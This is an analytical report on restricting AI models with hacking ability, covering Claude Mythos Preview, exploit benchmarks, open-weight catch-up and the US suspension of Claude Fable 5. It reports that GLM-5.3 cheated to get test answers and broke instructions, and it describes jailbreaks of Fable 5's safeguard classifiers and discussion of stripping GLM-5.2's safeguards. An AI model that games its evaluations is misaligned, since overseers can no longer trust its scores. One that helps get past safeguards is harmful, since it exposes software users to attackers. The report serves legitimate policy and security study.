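The West is the clearest case of a recovery in supply. Fentanyl concentrations in patients' urine there rose by 268% between the third quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, to about 50% above their level at the start of 2023. Powder had largely displaced counterfeit pills, which are generally weaker. Among fentanyl deaths in the region, the share with evidence of powder rose by 74% between early 2023 and late 2025, and the share with evidence of pills fell by 72%. Overdose deaths rose in several western states from late 2024. Methamphetamine purity also recovered faster near the Mexican border after the 1995 shortage, so new supply may reach the West first. In other regions, fentanyl concentrations were still falling or low.

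Other drugs have also appeared. Cychlorphine, an opioid up to ten times as strong as fentanyl, is now being added to drugs without buyers' knowledge, according to CBS News (2026). Medetomidine, a veterinary sedative like xylazine, is now found in the supply too. One American laboratory identified 27 new drugs in 2025 and 23 in less than five months of 2026. New drugs were also arriving before the shortage, so the shortage may not have caused these changes.

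### Pressure on sellers and pressure on chemicals

Traffickers who lose a supplier or a chemical "can usually just replace it", as Caulkins put it in an Inter-American Dialogue article (2026). If Chinese enforcement did cause or deepen the shortage, the question is why fentanyl makers, who can use many different chemicals, could not quickly replace what they lost.

The shortage may have occurred partly because so many of the sellers were in one country. The shortages of 1995 and 2007 each followed the loss of a single large firm. The fentanyl trade relied on hundreds of Chinese companies, but one government had authority over all of them, and makers in both Mexico and Canada bought from them. A producer can switch from a listed chemical to an unlisted one in the same seller's catalogue, but closing the company removes the whole catalogue, and deleting its advertisements makes every product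 harder to find. A seller who fears arrest may also refuse orders for chemicals that are still legal. Pressure on sellers can therefore matter even when substitutes are plentiful, because the same people sell them.

Deterrence works only as long as sellers believe the threat. An employee of a chemical manufacturer in Hubei told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some companies had left the business after 2023, but that selling controlled chemicals to customers abroad, including in Mexico, was still "not much trouble". Enforcement varied a good deal between localities. Fentanyl producers could also turn to suppliers in other countries, such as India.

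Since then, governments have returned to listing chemicals. In 2025 the United States imposed tariffs on China to press it to act on precursors (Felbab-Brown, Caulkins and colleagues, *What Washington Can Do to Address Fentanyl Flows from China*, 2025). That November China put 13 fentanyl precursors under export control for shipments to the United States, Mexico and Canada, and it added three more in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation*, 2026). By September it required permits for 18 drug-making chemicals bound for North America (Fortune, *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S*, 2026). *Why China's Chemical Curbs Barely Dent Mexico's Fentanyl Supply* (Martinez, 2026) attributes the limited effect on Mexico's supply to designer precursors, which the lists do not cover.

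Chinese police can still act against sellers of chemicals that are not on a control list. In August 2026, they arrested 21 people in a joint case with the FBI over unlisted precursors for synthetic cannabinoids.

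## Claude Mythos Preview, withheld in April 2026

Most successful chemical controls worked for a year or two, until drug makers found another source. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, hoped only for a shorter delay when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It expected other developers to catch up soon and wanted to give the people who maintain important software a head start.

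### What Anthropic withheld and who could use it

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that turned out to be very good at hacking. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of April 7, that the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

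Anthropic limited the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it admitted about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it merged the project into a larger programme in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, an arrangement closer to a chemical licence than to a ban.

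Anthropic also delayed the release to give itself time to work on safeguards. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It planned a general release once it had built them.

An attacker needs to find a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a program, and write an exploit, which uses that weakness to make the program do something it should not. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic restricted the model largely because of its ability to write exploits. The distinction matters because the available substitutes were much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

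### Finding flaws with other models

Within two days of the announcement, the security company AISLE published a test that many sceptics took as proof that the restriction was pointless. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the company isolated the code containing flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight models spotted the flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens, the units of text that models process. On the harder OpenBSD flaw, one of the eight models worked it out fully, a second got part of the way, and another declared the code safe.

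After a reader's challenge, Fort also gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code. Only one correctly found no vulnerability in all three attempts, and three still reported a vulnerability every time. A model that reports a vulnerability in any code will also catch every real flaw, so the score of eight out of eight is less impressive than it looks. Fort accepts that such a model would overwhelm the people who check its reports. AISLE answers that the system built around a model should filter out the errors, and it sells such a system.

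The main objection to the test is that AISLE had already done the hard part by choosing which code to look at. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test without that help. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, tested three leading closed models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two that it classed as open-source (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus). Each model had eight attempts at each task. It received the whole file containing the flaw in one version, and only the faulty function, a short section of the file, in the other.

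| What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One function with background information (AISLE) | All 8 models found it | 1 of 8 models worked it out fully |
| One function (Semgrep) | All 3 closed models found it in every attempt, Qwen in 7 of 8 | Opus 4.6 and Qwen each worked it out fully once in 8 attempts |
| The whole file (Semgrep) | Only GPT-5.4 put it first, in 2 of 8 attempts | Only Qwen put it first, in 1 of 8 attempts |

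None of the five models reliably found either flaw in the whole file. Even this test was easier than a real search, because someone hunting for unknown flaws must first choose among thousands of files. But Semgrep notes that a cheap model that needs ten attempts may still be worth using if each attempt costs a tenth as much. That works only if someone can tell the one good report from the nine bad ones.

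AISLE's record on real software is better evidence than its test. Fort reports that the company has used models from several developers to find more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects since mid-2025. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* argues that defenders should assume the ability is already public. It was probably available before April 2026 to teams with the expertise to build a good scanning system.

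The results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support the same conclusion. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview produced five reports: three were wrong, one described an ordinary bug and one a real but minor vulnerability (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos did better than the earlier tools. Those tools had already removed the easier flaws, so the result shows that Mythos Preview added little on thoroughly searched code, but most software has had far less attention than curl.

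Recorded flaws rose sharply at larger organisations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations in the public register that the security industry uses. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

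The jump does not prove that the new model was much better at finding flaws. Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of computing at the time, and a search on that scale with an older model would also have found many flaws. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered. Both came partly from its skill at writing exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

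### Turning flaws into working exploits

The gap between Mythos Preview and other models was large at exploiting software flaws. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known, since repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code, and measures how far the model gets on a ladder of 16 steps. The top step is full code execution, where the attacker can run any instructions inside the program. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview reached it on 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model on the scoreboard reached it, on two flaws and with the help of special software.

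A second test, ExploitGym, covers 898 flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other programs, with the usual defences switched off and a two-hour limit. Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit for the intended flaw in 157 cases, while Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, managed 15. ExploitGym estimates that only about 65% of the flaws allow full code execution, so the success rates among those flaws would be about 27% and 3%.

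Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests like these into a single index of cyber ability. It fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025 and calculated when the line would reach each new model's score. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of this trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public at about the same time, was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

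Some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos Preview on many tests, and that GPT-5.5's release had caused no disaster. Epoch AI attributes part of this to a mix-up between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version, which was about level with GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger one in April. Many of the older tests had also become too easy to separate the two models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a newer version in May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed one simulated network attack in six of ten attempts and a harder one, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

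The two intervals still overlap, so the index alone does not rule out a small difference between the models, but the ExploitBench results make that unlikely.

The ability to write exploits is especially dangerous in the days or weeks after a developer publishes a patch, because the patch shows attackers where the flaw was and users who have not updated are still exposed. According to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches into working exploits by itself. The company's public models could also do this with their safeguards switched off, though less often. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore kept the most capable of these models from attackers, but preventing misuse of the public models still depended on their safeguards.

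### How far behind the open-weight models were in July

Since users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, the length of the delay depended mainly on how quickly those models improved. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put them four to seven months behind the best closed models. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

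AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as analysing a program or breaking weak encryption, at four levels of difficulty from technical beginner to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a group of cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The main range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours.

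On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, performed like Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The gap of four to seven months comes from these two results. AISI gives less weight to the result on The Last Ones because it has few cyber ranges, and because a model may stop halfway for lack of planning ability rather than hacking skill. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) separately found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

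The open-weight models were also much cheaper to use, at the prices their developers advertised:

| Models compared | Cost of a task that both always solved | Cost of one full range attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 and $6.12 | $85 and $46 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 and $0.28 | $85 and $1.19 |

A cheaper model is not always a full substitute. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the separate tasks but did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model. AISI ran the open-weight models on other companies' servers, so its actual costs may have differed.

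The institute says it has probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them. It also notes that its ranges are easier to attack than a well-protected company, since they have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It cautions that the measured lag does not predict when an open-weight model will match the unusually large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

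That last caveat changes the estimated date by roughly seven months. If open-weight models reproduce the jump with the usual lag of four to seven months, they would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026, counting from April 7. If they keep to the older trend, Mythos Preview's seven-month lead is added to the lag, and the date moves to between March and June 2027. Cheng and colleagues forecast in late May that models of this level would be widely available within six to twelve months, which covers most of the time between the two estimates.

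The first strong candidate to catch up was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16. AISI and CAISI tested it together before Moonshot published the weights. The table gives the results in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | Much higher |
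| ExploitBench, full code execution | – | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | – | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 did clearly better than GLM-5.2 on both tests, only a month after GLM-5.2 came out. But it could not complete any exploits of the kind that had worried Anthropic most. The institutes called the results preliminary because they could run only a few tests on the model.

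They had also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A person with harmful aims would normally face those safeguards, but Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The practical gap for such a person was therefore smaller than the gap in the table, and there may have been no gap on the easier tasks.

Tests by the security company Irregular show the same pattern. According to its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios, which no publicly tested model could do at the end of 2025. It solved nothing in the hardest set, where a model has to find and exploit new flaws in real products.

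### Open-weight models since August

In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a stronger model trained specifically for cybersecurity. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks as part of a staged release. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, require organisations to register before using the models most capable of writing exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

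People disagree about whether GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, thinks it is. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold "by all measures" and that little had changed in the world in the month after its release.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the model turned fixes Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. On similar work, Mythos Preview had succeeded on 8 of 18 fixes, but the two results are hard to compare. One counts releases and the other counts individual fixes, and the exploits may not have given the attacker the same degree of control.

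The broader measurements put GLM-5.3 lower. Barry placed it first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If that lag is counted from its August release, GLM-5.3 matches the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Irregular's testers recorded successful multi-stage attacks but also found that the model broke its instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that it had cheated to get some answers. Some of its test scores may therefore overstate what it can do.

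The consulting firm Booz Allen compared nine American and nine Chinese models in September on their ability to find flaws and carry out complete attacks. CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026) reported that Mythos scored 80 points, that the next best model scored 49, and that only Mythos completed a whole attack without human help. Booz Allen expected most of the other models to catch up within six months.

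In the same comparison, a weaker Claude model, Sonnet, scored only 13 points on its own. But it performed about as well as Mythos when the testers connected it to an attack harness, software that links a model to hacking tools and keeps it on course through a long operation. If that result holds elsewhere, a capable group could make up for much of the lack of Mythos with better software. The restriction would then mainly hold back people who cannot write such software or get it from someone else.

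On balance, no open-weight model had clearly matched Mythos Preview's exploit skill by early December 2026, although GLM-5.3 could already do some of the same work. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight leader in general ability, may be closer than GLM-5.3, but Kimi K3's results show that general ability and exploit skill can differ widely.

The best closed models have meanwhile improved. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the hardest cyber range AISI had built. A model that matches Mythos Preview therefore no longer matches the frontier, and defenders with access to the newest closed models still have a lead.

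### What the delay bought defenders

The restriction probably kept this level of exploit skill away from most attackers for at least the five months until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, and possibly until now. By August, four closed models on public sale had completed The Last Ones, so the delay also depended on other developers keeping their safeguards in place and checking their customers.

Withholding the model may also have slowed its competitors. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of training GLM-5.2, released in June, on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a technique known as distillation. Z.ai did not respond to the suspicion. If it is right, restricting a model also protects it from being copied in this way, because rivals cannot get its outputs to train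 on. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

How well defenders used the time depended mostly on whether they had staff to fix the flaws the model found. After about six weeks, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Large companies could act on the reports because they own their code and pay people to maintain it. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many fixes as usual, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before.

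Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, could not repair flaws as fast as Anthropic reported them. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws, and the projects had repaired 75. It was still early, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average. But some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

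The figures had improved little by about September. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, went through Anthropic's public ledger and counted 26,153 findings. People had checked and entered only 2,736 of them in the ledger, and 202 had a confirmed repair. Of the findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers and not withdrawn, about 9% were fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repairs, which is still under 2% of all findings. The ledger seems to cover only Anthropic's scans of open-source code, so it leaves out whatever the partners fixed in their own products.

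The ledger also suggests that the danger was smaller than the first figures implied. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic had published too few details for outsiders to judge its claims. The company's reason was that a full description of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. That is a good reason in each case, but withholding the details makes the project as a whole hard to check.

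Other models can also find many of the flaws, and for those the restriction mattered less than the money and organisation that came with it. Business customers used Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to repair more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for them. Fort had warned that presenting Mythos as indispensable could discourage organisations from using the tools they already had. A larger effort with public models, and more paid help for volunteers, might have repaired as much open-source code as early access to the best model.

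The exploit side is harder to judge, because nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had put the model on sale in April. Lambert took the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release as a sign that an open-weight Mythos would have been tolerable even in April. But there could also have been little harm in September because defenders had made good use of the previous five months. Lambert became less sure after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in late October, which some people called "Black October". The disclosures are not attacks, and nobody has established how many of them involved an open-weight model.

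More time would probably have helped only defenders who could also get their fixes to users quickly. The Firefox exploits that Lee describes started from fixes that Mozilla had already published. For flaws like those, getting updates to users sooner would protect people whether or not attackers have the best model, and would still protect them after the next open-weight model comes out.

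## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic itself decided who could use Mythos Preview. Two months later it put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. An order from the US Commerce Department then led Anthropic to shut the model down for everyone for 18 days. The dispute was mainly about whether other models could already do what had alarmed officials.

### From release to return

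On June 9, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of vetted partners in Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that blocked most hacking-related requests and passed them to an older, weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic had warned that narrower jailbreaks would be found.

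Within two days, on the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon has not confirmed the details.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) quotes its central demand, that Anthropic obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person", wherever located, access to the Mythos or Fable models. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers by about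 10 p.m. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Mythos 5 came back first, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations on June 26. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* puts the number at about 100. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left Fable 5 barred. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

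The department based the order on a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a rule on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. Three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, supported the opposite interpretation, and a bill to give it this power was still before Congress. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

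### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "was based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said that no other department had formally reviewed the order and that none needed to.

David Sacks, a presidential adviser, wrote on social media that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. A senior White House official also called export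 controls "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which had uncovered a few minor flaws that were already known. It argued that if every company had to recall products over such findings, nearly all new releases would stop. It did not object in principle to government power over releases, but it wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

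Several important claims rest on one side's word:

- **Whether Anthropic refused to act.** A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that the company's first answer was that it would do nothing, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic denied any refusal to resolve the issue. Anthropic did decline to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, however, and its source said the government gave it 90 minutes to do so without explaining the threat.
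- **What the jailbreak opened.** A senior official claimed that it gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic says it reached only routine defensive work.
- **Whether China was involved.** Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed person who said that officials suspected a China-linked group of having reached Mythos. Anthropic says the White House did not raise this in their talks about the jailbreak.

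If suspicion about China was a real motive, the order was partly meant to prevent diversion, and the availability of other models would have mattered less. Albergotti's source did not name the group or say how it got access. Unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview in April using information from a data breach, so the worry was plausible. But a breach of Mythos does not by itself explain why the government kept Fable 5 off the market after it allowed Mythos 5 to return.

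### Could other models do the same?

During the calls on June 12, before the letter arrived, Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was simple and that people could get the same results from other models. Officials answered that the jailbreak had unlocked dangerous abilities, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic later tested its claim and published the outcome in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's report described several vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified and included code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

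| Result in Amazon's report | Models that Anthropic says reproduced it |
|---|---|
| Identifying the vulnerabilities | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others |
| Demonstrating one exploit | All eight models named: Kimi K2.7, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) and five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 up to Opus 4.8 |

The list includes Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model that no government could withdraw. If the test is right, suspending Fable 5 did not stop anyone from getting these particular results.

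The test has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she judged that it described ordinary defensive work that any capable model can do. The report drew on open-source code with published flaws and new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. Sources familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on proofs of concept, short programs showing that a flaw is real (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Security teams write these routinely, but an attacker can also start from one.

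Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter making the same case. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their view that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris believed that no other outside expert had read the Amazon report at the time, so most signers were relying on their general knowledge of the models. Their claim holds up well for finding flaws but is weaker for writing exploits, where Mythos Preview had been far ahead of every other model tested.

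Anthropic's post contradicts the letter on this point. It describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, and Fable 5 is the same model behind stronger safeguards. Anthropic therefore claimed that the jailbreak had not reached the abilities that lacked substitutes, not that the underlying model had substitutes.

A comparison that starts from flaws Fable 5 found can show only how many of those flaws other models also find. The set contained no flaw that the other models missed, so it can't show whether Fable 5 would find flaws that they wouldn't. The flaws were also easy, and some had been public for a while, so other models may have seen descriptions of them in training. Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts each model made or how often it succeeded, so readers can't tell whether a weaker model succeeded every time or once in many tries.

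A simple formula separates what the two sides were arguing about. Let M be a person's chance of completing a harmful task with the unrestricted model, S the chance with the best substitute, and p the chance of getting past the safeguards for that task:

added risk = p × (M − S)

For the tasks in Amazon's report, p was high because the researchers had found a way through, but M − S was about zero, so the added risk was too. For the hardest exploits, M − S was probably large and p was unknown. Using invented figures, if M were 60%, S were 35% and p were 2%, the added risk would be half a percentage point (0.02 × 25). If p were 50%, it would be 12.5 points.

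The order therefore made sense only if the bypass was a sign that people could also get past the safeguards on much harder tasks. Anthropic argued that it was not. The company had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and it said Amazon's technique had got only requests in that margin past the classifiers. That is plausible, since a classifier may let a borderline request through and still stop an obvious one. A test of the same technique on hard exploits would have settled the matter, but neither side published one.

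Officials seem to have judged the model by a threshold. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, GPT-5.5's ability to reproduce Amazon's results was irrelevant. But attackers can use only the abilities they can reach, and the official did not say how much of the model's ability the bypass had exposed.

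On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, also had the ability of concern, and whether the Commerce Department had tested them all against the same standard. Rep. Liccardo's office published their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). At the July hearing, Kessler said that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models and pointed to CAISI, but he did not describe any such comparison of models.

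### What ordinary users did

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 13, the day after the order, at first only to subscribers to its coding service (Caixin, *New Model Sends Zhipu AI's Stock Soaring*, 2026). It published the weights a few days later. GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as a Claude model from February, but it was a closer substitute in everyday programming. Sacks, who had defended the order, called the model "just a tick below Opus 4.8".

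The best usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send work to many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) compiled its weekly traffic, measured in tokens sent to the models. The table gives each company's share. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Week | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Five Chinese developers combined | Anthropic's traffic, trillion tokens |
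|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2–8 | 19.1% | 3.4% | 10.5% | 0% | 28.9% | 66.8% | 4.6 |
| June 9–15 | 20.7% | 2.9% | 8.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 67.6% | 6.0 |
| June 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 67.2% | 5.7 |
| June 23–29 | 17.6% | 4.5% | 7.3% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 65.8% | 5.6 |

GLM-5.2 seems to have taken users largely from other Chinese models. The figures do not support the conclusion in *Quantitative Analysis* that it took most of the share Anthropic lost. Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points after the week of the order, but Z.ai gained more than twice that. The combined share of the five Chinese developers was about two thirds before Fable 5 came out and slipped slightly by the end of June.

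Anthropic's loss also looks smaller when compared with the week before the release. Fable 5's launch had raised the company's traffic by almost a third. After the shutdown, traffic fell by only about 5% and stayed roughly a fifth above its early June level. Many users probably switched to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sells on the same platform, and such switching doesn't change the company's share.

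The daily figures separate the two events a little better. On June 13, 14 and 15, with Fable 5 gone, traffic to Z.ai's older GLM-5.1 was below its usual level. It jumped to about four times that level on June 16, when GLM-5.2 reached OpenRouter, and traffic to GLM-5.2 overtook it two days later. Part of the dip was a weekend lull, but there was no rush to Z.ai in those three days. The 0% in the table apparently leaves out GLM-5.1, which had one or two percent of the traffic in early June, so Z.ai's real gain was somewhat smaller than the table shows.

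Demand for Chinese models was growing well before the order, mainly because they were cheap. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) put the price of a million output tokens at $50 for Fable 5 and $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Quartz (2026) reported that American companies had sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter traffic to Chinese models every week since early February, with a peak of 46%. Fortune (2026) reported a record 58% by mid-July, two weeks after Fable 5 came back. If the suspension had been the main cause, the trend should have slowed when it ended.

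Some of the most quoted growth figures start from a very low base. Vercel, which also gives developers access to many models, said that GLM-5.2's daily traffic grew about 27-fold in its first full week, as might happen with any popular new model. In a July 2 Reuters report by Chen and Soni, some experts attributed part of the demand to the order and the delayed release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. One expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", in which developers send some work to the Chinese model and keep their American suppliers. Large companies take months to change models, and many banks and security firms will not use a Chinese one.

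OpenRouter's customers are developers who can switch models easily, so its data probably overstate how much other users switched. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports a broader measure that changed slowly. Among businesses that buy AI through the payments company Ramp, the share paying for platforms that serve open models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Nobody seems to have published a survey asking Fable 5's customers what they used during the suspension.

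Investors reacted more strongly than users. Z.ai's shares, which trade in Hong Kong under the name Zhipu, rose 32.8% on June 15, the first trading day after the order. But Z.ai had also released GLM-5.2 that weekend. Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) reported that the shares had just fallen 45% in two weeks, ahead of a date when early investors could start selling. Even after the jump, they were 27% below their late-May peak. They continued to rise, and the company's market value passed HK$1 trillion on June 22, according to Chang and Feng's *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion*. The share price reflects what investors expected from both the new model and a weakened rival, so it cannot be used to tell which mattered more.

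### Misuse during the suspension

None of these figures shows what people with harmful aims did. OpenRouter counts tokens without showing what they were used for, and attackers would be a tiny part of its traffic. The nearest thing to evidence is that R Street Institute's *Model Panic* mentions people on Russian-language hacker forums discussing how to remove GLM-5.2's safeguards. This doesn't show that they used the model, and they might have discussed it even without the order, because GLM-5.2 was a strong new model that anyone could download.

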